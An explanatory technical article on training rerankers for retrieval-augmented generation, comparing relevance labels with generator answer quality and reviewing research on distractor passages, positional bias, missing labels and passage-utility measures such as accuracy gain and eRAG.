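# Training rerankers on relevance labels or on answer quality in retrieval-augmented generation

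## What does a reranker do, and what is it trained on?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system looks up text when a user asks a question, for instance in Wikipedia, on the web or in a company's files, and a language model uses that text to answer. This gives the model facts that its training did not cover or that have changed since.

A RAG system usually has three parts. The retriever is a fast first stage that searches the whole collection and returns a candidate pool, often of 100 passages. The reranker is a slower, more accurate model that rescores those candidates and sorts them by the new score. The generator is the language model that writes the answer. It receives only the reranker's top passages, and the number it receives is called the passage budget.

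Most rerankers are trained on relevance labels, which are stored judgements of whether a passage matches a query. Users of a RAG system read the answer but seldom look at the ranking, so some researchers have begun to train rerankers on the quality of the generator's answers instead. Whether this helps depends first on how much the two targets differ.

### One question, three stages

*MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a large Microsoft dataset of the same name, gives the example question "tablespoon in cup", with the answer "16". Suppose a RAG system receives this question. The retriever returns 100 candidate passages, perhaps using BM25, a formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. A few candidates state the conversion, others explain how to choose measuring spoons, and some are recipes that contain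 both words. The reranker gives each candidate its own score, and the system copies the five highest-scoring passages into a prompt with the question. The generator then writes "16 tablespoons".

In *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) retrieve 100 passages of 100 words each with BM25 and pass three or five of them to the generator, depending on the dataset. At least 95 passages therefore never reach the generator. The reranker cannot supply a passage that the retriever missed, so it affects the answer only by determining which few passages the generator receives and in what order.

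### How a reranker scores a passage

Many retrievers are bi-encoders, which turn the query and each passage into separate vectors and compare the vectors. A system can compute the passage vectors once and store them, which makes search fast, but only the final comparison relates the query to the passage. Most rerankers are cross-encoders. A cross-encoder takes a single sequence containing a start marker, the query, a separator and the passage, and returns one relevance score, as *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) describes for a small model in its search system. Because both texts are in one sequence, the model's attention layers can relate every word of the query to every word of the passage.

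A cross-encoder needs a full pass through the network for every query-passage pair, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. A pool of 100 passages requires 100 passes, and a collection of 8.8 million would require 8.8 million, so cross-encoders score only the pool. *Lychee-Reranker* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which a model encodes passages in advance and a second network relates the query to the stored encodings.

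Recent rerankers often start from a general language model. The prompt holds an instruction, the query and the passage, and asks whether the passage meets the requirements, yes or no. The score compares the model's raw outputs $z$ for the two words:

$$s(q,p)=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

All of these models are pointwise, meaning they score one passage at a time. *ERank* (2025) is also pointwise, but it replaces the yes and no labels with whole-number scores from 0 to 10, on the grounds that two labels are too coarse.

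A pairwise reranker takes the query and two passages and predicts which passage is more relevant. One hundred candidates make 4,950 pairs, so developers tend to run a pairwise model only after a pointwise one has narrowed the list. In *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) used a keyword search, then a pointwise model called MonoBERT, then a pairwise model called DuoBERT.

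A listwise reranker takes many candidates at once and returns them in order. *FRESCO* (2026) reprints the prompt for RankGPT, a well-known listwise reranker. The prompt contains 20 numbered passages and an instruction to output only their numbers, in descending order of relevance. RankZephyr, a listwise model distilled from GPT-4, sorts longer lists one section at a time by moving a window along them, according to *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026). A listwise reranker can also score candidates without generating text. QRRanker, the model in *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026), processes all candidates in one pass and derives their scores from attention patterns, so it cannot produce a malformed list.

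In a setwise variant, the model picks the best passage from a small group, and a sorting algorithm builds the ranking from many such picks. *Rank-R1* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write out reasoning before it picks.

### Where relevance labels come from

The most widely used training labels come from MS MARCO. Bajaj and colleagues took about a million questions from Bing's search logs. For each question, Bing supplied about ten passages, and a human editor wrote an answer from them and marked the passages they had used. Those marks became the relevance labels. Editors did not have to mark every passage that could have supported an answer, so the dataset's creators describe the labels as incomplete. Editors saw the passages side by side, as Arabzadeh and colleagues point out, and apparently no one encouraged them to look for the best one.

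The resulting dataset covers many queries but has few labels for each. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) reports 532,761 labels for 502,940 training queries, or 1.06 per query. Arabzadeh and colleagues found that 94% of the 6,980 queries in the development set have one labelled passage and none has more than four. The dataset has no negative labels, so developers take negatives from the BM25 results. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of the field, calls these pseudo-labels because no annotator confirmed that the passages are irrelevant.

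TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST, goes the other way: few queries, many judgements. In the 2019 track, research groups submitted 37 sets of rankings for the passage task. NIST pooled the ten highest passages from every submission and had an assessor grade them. A classifier then proposed further passages that looked likely to be relevant, and the assessor graded at least 100 of those too. The final collection holds 9,260 judgements for 43 queries, about 215 for each. Assessors used four grades:

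- 3, perfectly relevant: the passage is about the query and has the exact answer.
- 2, highly relevant: some answer is there, perhaps unclear or buried in other material.
- 1, related: the passage "seems related to the query but does not answer it".
- 0, irrelevant.

When Craswell and colleagues compute measures that need a yes-or-no label, they count only grades 2 and 3 as relevant. Their main measure, nDCG, still gives one point to a related passage (grade 1), so a ranking can earn credit for a passage that an assessor explicitly found not to contain an answer. In a RAG system, such a passage may be a distractor, which shares the query's subject but lacks the answer and can mislead the generator.

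The annotators' instructions matter more here than the number of annotators. TREC assessors graded how relevant a passage was to a query. MS MARCO editors wrote an answer and then marked the passages they had used, so their labels are closer to a record of usefulness than the word "relevance" suggests. But those passages were useful to a person who could see ten passages and draw on prior knowledge.

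Language models now produce many of the labels. *ResRank* (2026) uses Qwen3-Max to regrade passages on a four-point scale, where grade 1 covers passages that mention the keywords but have "low utility". *E2Rank* (2025) trains on complete rankings written by Qwen3-32B. The paper treats these rankings as noisy because, on MS MARCO queries, the model put the human-labelled passage first only slightly more than half the time. *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) uses what it calls silver labels for questions about whole books, where no annotator marked the evidence. An embedding model searches the book three times, with the question, with the answer and with both together. GPT-5.4 then selects, from the ten best chunks, those relevant to the question and its reference answer. This procedure takes the right answer into account but does not check whether a generator, given those chunks, would produce that answer.

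### Turning labels into a loss

Training adjusts the reranker so that a loss, a number computed from its scores and the labels, goes down. The pointwise choice is binary cross-entropy. Write $s_i$ for the raw score of passage $i$, $y_i$ for its label (1 or 0) and $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Then

$$L_{\text{point}}=-\sum_i \big[\,y_i\log\sigma(s_i)+(1-y_i)\log(1-\sigma(s_i))\,\big]$$

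The usual contrastive or listwise choice is InfoNCE. It turns the scores of all $n$ passages for a query into shares that add up to one, and penalises a small share for the labelled passage:

$$L_{\text{list}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a reranker gives three passages scores of 1, 2 and −1, and only the first is labelled relevant. The pointwise loss is 0.31 + 2.13 + 0.31 = 2.75, mostly from the second passage, which has a high score but no label. The labelled passage has a softmax share of 0.26, so the listwise loss is 1.35. Adding 5 to every score leaves the order and the listwise loss unchanged, but raises the pointwise loss to about 11 because that loss also depends on the absolute value of each score. Training with either loss pushes the second passage down the ranking, even if it contains the answer and the editor merely left it unmarked.

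"Pointwise" and "listwise" can describe either how a model takes its input or how its loss compares passages, so a pointwise model can train with a listwise loss, as in *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders* (Morand, Vast and colleagues, 2026). They trained 162 pointwise rerankers on MS MARCO queries, combining nine base models, six losses and three random seeds. InfoNCE and a loss that copies a teacher model's score gaps performed best across all the base models, and changing the loss made about as much difference as moving up one model size. The choice of negatives mattered at least as much. With harder negatives, a simple pairwise loss performed as well as a more elaborate method that copies a language model's rankings. These differences arose without any change in what counts as a good passage, so if a study switches from relevance labels to answer quality and also changes the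 loss or the negatives, their effect can easily be mistaken for that of the new target.

### Scoring a ranking and scoring an answer

The standard measure of a ranking is nDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain. Each passage contributes its grade, divided by a discount that grows with its position:

$$\text{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@}k=\frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{DCG@}k\text{ of the best possible order}}$$

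Suppose the tablespoon query has four candidates with grades 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a reranker puts them in the order 1, 3, 0, 2. The DCG is 1/1 + 3/1.585 + 0/2 + 2/2.322 = 3.75. The best order gives 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 + 0/2.322 = 4.76, so nDCG@4 is 3.75/4.76 = 0.79. Despite this fairly high score, a generator with a passage budget of one would receive only the grade-1 passage, on choosing measuring spoons. With MS MARCO's single label, nDCG reduces to $1/\log_2(r+1)$, where $r$ is the position of the labelled passage. This gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third.

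Researchers score generated answers with other measures, such as exact match and F1. Exact match is 1 if the generated answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise, usually after a script has lowercased the text and removed punctuation and articles. F1 measures word overlap as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of generated words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of reference words that occur in the generated answer).

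| Generated answer | Reference | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 tablespoons | 16 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| There are 16 tablespoons in a cup | 16 | 0 | 1/6 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 8 tablespoons | 16 tablespoons | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |

In the last two rows, a correct full sentence scores only 0.29, while a wrong quantity scores 0.50. A RAG system is meant to produce good answers, but these metrics measure answer quality crudely. A reranker trained on them will learn their biases, such as favoring passages that lead to short answers in the reference's wording.

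### What current rerankers learn from

Many other models are now built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Reranker or compared with it. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines its loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, which is "yes" for a positive document and "no" for a negative one. Zhao and colleagues have since trained Lychee-Reranker first on yes/no labels and then on graded scores from Qwen3-Reranker-8B.

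In *Yuanbao-Reranker*, a report from Tencent, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) use one teacher model, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, at nearly every step. They gather labelled pairs from more than twenty public datasets, including MS MARCO. They add synthetic pairs, which a language model generates by finding an answer in a document, locating the sentence that supports it and then writing the question. They use the teacher to remove pairs whose document does not answer the question, as well as negatives that it scores too close to the positive. The resulting training set has 2.75 million groups, each with one positive and three negatives. They train the student on both the labels and the gaps between the teacher's scores.

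| Reranker | How it scores | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker (2025) | pointwise, yes/no | binary labels on query–document pairs |
| ERank (2025) | pointwise, 0 to 10 | synthetic relevance scores for queries from MS MARCO and ReasonIR, a set of hard questions |
| E2Rank (2025) | listwise | full rankings from Qwen3-32B |
| QRRanker (2026) | listwise | annotated supporting facts from MuSiQue, silver evidence for NarrativeQA |
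| Lychee-Reranker (2026) | pointwise, yes/no | binary labels, then scores from Qwen3-Reranker-8B |
| Rank-R1 (2026) | setwise | the one labelled MS MARCO passage among 20; ReasonIR for the largest version |
| Yuanbao-Reranker (2026) | pointwise, yes/no | public and synthetic labels, plus score gaps from Qwen3-Reranker-8B |

Xu and colleagues compared rerankers on five groups of benchmarks, giving every model the same 100 candidates. Their 8-billion-parameter model reached an average nDCG@10 of 74.2 (on a scale of 100) and their 4-billion-parameter model reached 73.6, both above the 72.7 of the Qwen3 teacher they learned from. The comparison did not include generated answers, so it does not measure how these gains affect the answers of a RAG system.

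Zhuang and colleagues train Rank-R1 on relevance labels using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and a reward strengthens the better ones. The reward is 1 when the model writes in the required format and picks the passage labelled relevant, and 0 otherwise. A reranker trained with reinforcement learning is therefore not necessarily trained on answer quality.

Wu and colleagues say rerankers are usually optimised on static, human-annotated labels, separately from the generator. "Human-annotated" is out of date for much of this table, because language models write the questions, assign the grades and act as teachers. The rest of the description holds, since none of these training signals depends on an answer that a generator wrote from the chosen passages.

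### The two objectives in symbols

For a query $q$ with candidate pool $C_q$, let $\pi_\theta(q,C_q)$ be the order that a reranker with parameters $\theta$ produces, and let $y_q$ be the stored labels. A relevance-trained reranker aims at the highest expected ranking quality:

$$J_{\text{rank}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\text{nDCG}\big(\pi_\theta(q,C_q),\,y_q\big)\Big]$$

In practice training minimises a smooth stand-in such as cross-entropy or InfoNCE, because nDCG changes in jumps whenever two passages swap places. For a RAG system, let $k$ be the passage budget, $G$ the generator, $a_q$ the reference answer and $M$ an answer measure such as exact match or F1. The aim is then the highest expected answer quality:

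$$J_{\text{answer}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[M\big(G(q,\ \text{top}_k\,\pi_\theta(q,C_q)),\ a_q\big)\Big]$$

Only $J_{\text{answer}}$ depends on the generator $G$. If a much stronger generator replaces a small one, $J_{\text{rank}}$ stays the same for every reranker, so the best reranker by that standard does not change, but $J_{\text{answer}}$ may change for every query. $J_{\text{answer}}$ also depends on the passage budget. nDCG adds up a separate contribution from each passage, whereas $G$ receives the chosen passages together, so one passage's contribution can depend on the others.

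Once the labels exist, the first objective takes far less computation, because its loss needs only those labels and the reranker's scores, while each evaluation of the second requires the generator to write an answer. In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trace the distinction between relevance and usefulness to a 1971 paper by William Cooper. They argue that relevance became the usual target because annotators can judge it from the text, whereas usefulness depends on a person's task and situation and is hard to observe. A generator removes much of that difficulty, since anyone can run it with a given passage and score the answer.

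The two objectives need not conflict. If a generator answered correctly when, and only when, a labelled passage was among its $k$ passages, $J_{\text{answer}}$ under exact match would equal the share of queries with a labelled passage in the top $k$. Moving labelled passages up the list could then never hurt an answer, and relevance training would be a sound, inexpensive substitute for training on answer quality. But real generators sometimes fail when given a labelled passage and sometimes succeed without one.

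## Why can a relevant passage fail to help a model answer?

A passage can be graded as relevant and still leave the generator's answer unchanged or make it worse. The cause may be the passage itself, the knowledge already stored in the generator's parameters, the rest of the prompt, or the relevance labels.

### The passage is on topic but lacks the answer

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, for which the retriever returns a passage about the colour of his first wife's horse. A human reader would notice the mismatch, but a generator may report the colour of the wrong horse.

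Some distractors do far more damage than others. To measure the difference, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a generator a query $q$ and one irrelevant passage $p$. The prompt tells it to answer from the passage, or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer is not there. The distracting effect is the probability that the generator answers anyway:

$$DE_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

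A score near 0 means the generator almost always abstains, and a score near 1 means it almost always answers. The score takes little compute because the generator only has to process the prompt, not write a full answer. But a generator may answer from memory rather than because the passage misled it. Amiraz and colleagues therefore compare scores only between passages for the same query, where memory should affect every score about equally.

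Amiraz and colleagues asked models which film has the song "On the Road Again" (*Honeysuckle Rose*). They had a language model write a passage that mentions, as a popular misconception, that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The passage's distracting effect was 0.97 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.31 for the 8-billion one and 0.04 for the 70-billion one. Another small model, Falcon-3-3B, named the wrong film even when the prompt also contained a passage with the right one. The scores ranked passages in much the same order across models, so the researchers regard distraction as largely a property of the passage. But a passage can still mislead some models much more often than others, as this example shows.

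Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, used the score to build two versions of prompts for questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. Each prompt has one relevant passage and four distractors. In one version all four distractors are weak (a distracting effect below 0.2), and in the other all four are hard (above 0.8). Both versions get the same value on standard ranking metrics. In nDCG, for example, an irrelevant passage adds nothing, however misleading it is.

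| Generator | Points lost with hard distractors | Accuracy with four weak distractors (%) | Accuracy with four hard distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 9.11 | 87.78 | 78.67 |
| Llama 8B | 7.22 | 89.44 | 82.22 |
| Llama 70B | 6.82 | 90.32 | 83.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.33 | 88.33 | 82.00 |
| Llama 3B | 5.55 | 81.11 | 75.56 |
| Gemma 4B | 5.11 | 84.00 | 78.89 |

The largest Llama model lost slightly more than the smallest. Amiraz and colleagues found the opposite trend when they put one distractor beside the relevant passage. The 3B, 8B and 70B Llama models lost 7.9, 6.2 and 4.9 points when a hard distractor replaced a weak one. Larger models may therefore handle a single distractor better, but hard distractors affected every model in both experiments.

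### Better retrievers return worse distractors

Reranking can move distracting passages toward the top instead of filtering them out. Amiraz and colleagues retrieved 20 passages per query, reranked them with a widely used cross-encoder, and averaged the distracting effect of the irrelevant passages at each rank. The irrelevant passages near the top were the most distracting, and reranking made those in the top five even more distracting on average. They argue that an irrelevant passage ranks high only if it looks like an answer, and that a passage that misleads the reranker is also likely to mislead the generator.

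In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested BM25 and a dense retriever called BGE, each with and without a reranker. The pipelines that found more relevant passages also returned more harmful distractors. With the dense retriever, more than 60% of queries had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages.

Stronger retrieval still improves accuracy overall. In the same experiments, adding the reranker to BM25 raised Qwen 7B's accuracy from 51% to 59% with five passages in ranked order, and replacing BM25 with BGE raised it to 68%. The benefit of the relevant passages that a better pipeline finds outweighs the harm from its distractors, but the distractors do reduce the gain, and nDCG does not measure that loss.

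### Do distractors still mislead newer models?

The amount by which irrelevant text lowers scores varies across tests from 2026. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added different kinds of irrelevant text to existing benchmarks in *Lost in the Noise*. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 on the clean version, 85.0 with a random document and 37.4 with a hard distractor. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell less, from 85.0 to 64.3. On SealQA, another question set, hard distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 1.6 points.

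A language model wrote these distractors for each question, so they may be more misleading than anything a retriever would find. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) used real documents instead. For each of 270 questions about long PDF files, they put the right document in the prompt with two or four others. The added documents were either on the same topic or random. Both kinds had similar lengths, so a difference in their effects should reflect topic and not length.

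| Generator | Right document only (%) | With four random documents (%) | With four on-topic documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Luo and colleagues found that on-topic documents did more harm than random ones for two of the three models, by at most 4.1 points. They report a statistically significant difference only for GPT-5 mini, after pooling the results for two and four documents. Their distractors may be milder than usual because they chose each one for its resemblance to the whole source document, whereas a reranker selects passages that resemble the question. The typical harm for a current model probably lies between these results and those of Lee and colleagues, and closer to the few points that Luo and colleagues found.

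In long prompts, even a small share of hard distractors can make a relevant passage less useful. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with one passage containing the answer and varying proportions of hard distractors and harmless filler. Accuracy fell steeply as the share of hard distractors rose from 0 to 10%, then much more slowly. In one setting, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total accuracy loss occurred between 0 and 10%.

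They trace the pattern to attention, the mechanism by which a model weights each part of its prompt. If hard distractors make up a share $p$ of the distracting text, the attention left for the answer-bearing passage is

$$\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1+(1-p)\,a+p\,b+c}$$

Here $a$ is the total pull on attention of the distracting text if all of it were filler, $b$ is its pull if all of it were hard distractors, and $c$ is the pull of the instructions and the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, $b$ was about 340 times $a$. When hard distractors make up 10% of the distracting text ($p = 10\%$), they receive $34/(34+0.9)$, or 97%, of the attention given to that text, so adding more hard distractors raises their share only slightly.

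The same curve limits how much filtering can help. Gao and colleagues shortened a prompt from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens by removing either hard distractors or random passages, and accuracy rose by about the same amount both ways. Which passages they removed mattered only below 47,000 tokens, where removing hard distractors left almost none. A reranker that picks five passages from 100 gains the benefit of a short prompt however it was trained. To gain the benefit of removing hard distractors as well, it must exclude nearly all of them, since even one would make up 20% of the five passages.

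Generators can also learn to resist distracting passages somewhat. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on prompts full of hard distractors. Its accuracy on Natural Questions prompts without any relevant passage rose from 12.8% to 32.0%, compared with 21.0% after fine-tuning on ordinary retrieved passages.

### The generator already knows the answer

If the question is "What is the capital of France?", a passage that names Paris is relevant, but almost any generator would answer correctly without it. The passage adds nothing and takes a place another passage could have used.

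How often this happens depends on the questions. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model answered 39.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly from prompts in which no passage contained the answer, compared with 12.8% on Natural Questions. Since those prompts were full of distractors, the model could probably have answered more questions from memory than these figures suggest.

On-topic text can even displace a correct answer that the generator would have given from memory. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a 2026 report on a new language model, compares the model's accuracy on factual questions with and without documents that are related to the question but lack its answer. Scores were 30–40% lower with the documents than without them. After the model was trained on questions with irrelevant context, the drop was 10%.

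Unlike most of the other causes, this cause should become more common as models improve, at least for well-known facts, because a model that remembers more needs fewer passages. It matters less for a company's private files or for recent news. Trappolini and colleagues exclude it from their experiments by design. They tell the generator not to use its own knowledge, and they count an answer as correct only if the prompt contained a relevant passage.

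### The generator cannot extract the answer

In another example from *The Power of Noise*, the question was who owned the Millennium Falcon, a spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. The only passage in the prompt stated that Han Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian in a card game. The generator answered "Han Solo".

At first, models seemed to fail very often even when given a relevant passage. Cuconasu and colleagues gave four models only the gold passage, the one annotators had marked as containing the answer, and accuracy ranged from 21% for MPT to 56% for Llama 2.

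Much of this came from the prompt, which asked for at most five tokens and let the model reply "NO-RES" instead of answering. Generation also stopped after 15 tokens. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the test with newer models and found that Llama 3 scored only 15% with the gold passage alone. In 73.6% of its outputs, it wrote placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, instead of an answer. They then used each model's own chat format, dropped the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option, and allowed 100 tokens.

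| Generator | Gold passage, original prompt (%) | Gold passage, revised prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 87.0 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 85.7 |
| Falcon3 | 71.3 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 87.1 |

The revised figures may slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference string, and longer outputs are more likely to contain it. But string matching also rejects correct answers. Gao and colleagues checked 200 responses to multi-step questions from HotpotQA and found 36 correct answers that did not match the reference wording. Real extraction failures on simple factual questions are therefore probably rarer than the remaining 13–19% of errors, and extraction failure has weakened as a cause more clearly than any other.

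### What became of the random passages

*The Power of Noise* is best known for finding that adding passages picked at random from Wikipedia often raised accuracy. Cuconasu and colleagues had expected them to lower it. With four retrieved passages, filling the rest of Llama 2's prompt with random ones raised accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a relative gain of 35%. Reddit posts and strings of random words also raised accuracy. If this held in general, relevance would be a poor guide to choosing passages, since one with no connection to the query could be worth including.

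Adding random passages does not generally improve accuracy. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the benefit in the original set-up, but with the original prompt Mistral, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5 did best when they were given only the gold passage. Llama 3's accuracy rose from 15% to 69% with 12 random passages, because the extra text reduced the number of placeholders it produced. With the revised prompt, adding 14 random passages left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower for all five models. Under a differently worded prompt, Qwen2.5 still improved slightly, from 76.1% to 78.4%.

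The random passages had helped mostly by compensating for a fault in the prompt. Developers have no good reason to add random passages to a current model's prompt, and a reranker trained on a generator with a similar fault could learn to favour passages only because they prevent malformed output.

### The passage repeats another, or helps only beside another

Take the question "Which river runs through the city where Marie Curie was born?" and three candidates. Two are biographies that give her birthplace as Warsaw, and the third is a description of Warsaw that mentions the Vistula. Suppose an assessor gives the biographies grade 2 and the description grade 1, since it never mentions Curie. With a passage budget of two, the best order by nDCG puts both biographies in the prompt:

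| Passages in the prompt | DCG@2 | nDCG@2 | Both facts present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography, biography | 2 + 2/1.585 = 3.26 | 1.00 | no |
| Biography, description | 2 + 1/1.585 = 2.63 | 0.81 | yes |

The second biography is relevant but doesn't help, because its only useful fact is already in the first. The description seems weak by itself, but it completes the answer when combined with a biography. If the generator can give Curie's birthplace without retrieval, the description is the only one of the three passages that helps.

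Zhang and colleagues note that most methods still judge each document separately because that keeps labelling and training manageable. Labels based on a generator's answers have the same problem if the generator saw only one passage at a time. In the Curie example, a generator without prior knowledge would fail on each passage alone, so all three would appear useless. Better models still face this problem, although a model that remembers more facts will need fewer passages to complete the chain.

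### The passage is in the wrong place

Language models often use text at the beginning or end of a prompt better than text in the middle, an effect called "lost in the middle". nDCG instead gives less weight to lower-ranked passages because a human reader may stop before reaching them.

Trappolini and colleagues tested this by moving one relevant passage through a list of irrelevant ones, using Qwen 7B and questions from three datasets. nDCG fell with each step the passage moved down the list, while accuracy was high when the passage was at either end and lower in between. Cuconasu and colleagues ran a very similar test with the same model in their 2025 study of positional bias and report the figures. In the table, position 5 is nearest the question.

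| Position of the relevant passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy among weak distractors (%) | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Accuracy with a hard distractor at position 5 (%) | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Accuracy was highest when the relevant passage was in the position with the lowest nDCG. But accuracy varied by less than 4 points across positions, and one hard distractor in the last position lowered it by more than that wherever the relevant passage was placed.

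The effect was smaller still with real retrieval results. Cuconasu and colleagues arranged the top five passages from the dense retriever and reranker in several ways, including an order that put the highest-ranked passages in the model's favoured positions. Qwen 7B's accuracy was 71.7% with that order and 71.0% with a random shuffle, and none of the arrangements differed significantly from shuffling. The highest-ranked passages include both the relevant ones and the most harmful distractors, so putting them in favoured positions increases the influence of both.

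Position mattered more in the older experiments. When Llama 2 received the gold passage and 18 distractors, its accuracy was 38% with the gold passage next to the question, 23% with it at the far end and 18% with it in the middle. Part of the improvement since then may come from shorter prompts rather than better models. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed a maths problem in the middle of an 8,000-token prompt, and some recent open models did badly. Kimi K2.5 solved 40% of the problems and a Qwen model solved 4%. Repeating the problem at the end of the prompt brought all nine models to within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. Those prompts did not contain retrieved passages, so the result is weak evidence about a list of five passages. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that the architecture itself produces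 the U-shaped effect of position, though it leaves open whether special training could overcome it. When a reranker can select only a few passages, which ones it selects matters much more than their order.

### A useful passage was never labelled

A passage can also help a model answer without being labeled relevant. For the Millennium Falcon question, the gold passage comes from the article on the ship. An article on Lando Calrissian might also mention that he lost the ship to Han Solo, and a generator could answer from either. Only the passage from the ship's article is labeled, so a reranker gets no credit for ranking the other one first. Cuconasu and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages may contain other passages with the answer that they do not count as gold.

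Missing labels can make relevance and usefulness seem less closely related than they are, because a passage treated as irrelevant may improve an answer by containing it. Careful distractor experiments therefore screen out such passages. Amiraz and colleagues discard any passage that contains the reference answer or from which a separate model can infer it. Gao and colleagues also have a language model look for paraphrases of the answer. Luo and colleagues ask a model to answer the question from each candidate's title and abstract, remove the candidate if the model answers correctly, and check the remaining ones by hand.

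Rerankers often learn from data without such checks. Developers commonly discard negatives that score too high, as Amiraz and colleagues describe, but a high-scoring negative may be either a passage that answers the question but was never labelled relevant, or a very convincing distractor. The reranker should promote the unlabelled answer and demote the distractor, but developers can't tell which is which from the score alone. A generator's answers can partly distinguish them, so training on those answers may recover useful passages that the annotators missed. More complete relevance labels would bring the same gain without changing the training objective.

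## How can a passage's usefulness to a model be measured?

Training a reranker on a generator's answers requires a score for how much each passage helped. In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhang and colleagues classify these scores by whether they apply to one generator or to generators in general, and by whether they depend on the other passages in the prompt. The scores also differ in how much computation they require. In the table, a run means the generator reads one prompt and either writes an answer or scores a given one.

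| Signal | What it needs besides the passages | Runs for $k$ passages | Runs for 20 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain | reference answer | $k+1$ | 21 |
| eRAG score | reference answer | $k$ | 20 |
| Answer likelihood | reference answer, token probabilities | $k$ | 20 |
| Stated judgement | nothing | 1 for the whole list, or $k$ | 1 or 20 |
| Attention weights | access to the model's internals | 1 | 1 |
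| Leave-one-out | a way to score an answer | $k+1$ | 21 |
| Shapley value | a way to score an answer | $2^k$ | 1,048,576 |

### Comparing answers with and without a passage

The most direct measure is the gain in accuracy over answering without any passage. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the utility of passage $p$ for generator $G$ on query $q$ as

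$$u_q(p)=\text{Acc}(G(q,p))-\text{Acc}(G(q,\varnothing))$$

Acc is 1 if the answer contains a reference answer and 0 otherwise, so the gain, Acc with the passage minus Acc without it, is 1, 0 or −1. Under this definition, a passage is useful only if the gain is 1, which means the generator fails without the passage and succeeds with it.

If the generator already answers a question correctly from memory, no passage can score above 0. Llama 3.1-8B answered 75.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly without passages, so no passage counts as useful for about three quarters of that dataset. That is reasonable if only the correct answer matters, but a passage can also give users a source to check, as Zhang, Bi and colleagues acknowledge.

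An earlier measure, eRAG, omits the comparison with no passage. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give the generator each retrieved passage alone, let it write an answer, and compare that answer with the reference $a_q$ using the task's own measure $M$, such as exact match:

$$\text{eRAG}_q(p)=M\big(G(q,\{p\}),\,a_q\big)$$

These scores replace the relevance labels in nDCG or another ranking measure. If $M$ is the accuracy measure above, eRAG and the accuracy gain rank the passages for one query in the same order, because the no-passage result is the same for all of them. The two measures differ between queries because the no-passage result varies. If a generator can name the capital of France without a passage, eRAG gives the top score to every passage that leaves its answer correct, even an irrelevant one about French cheese.

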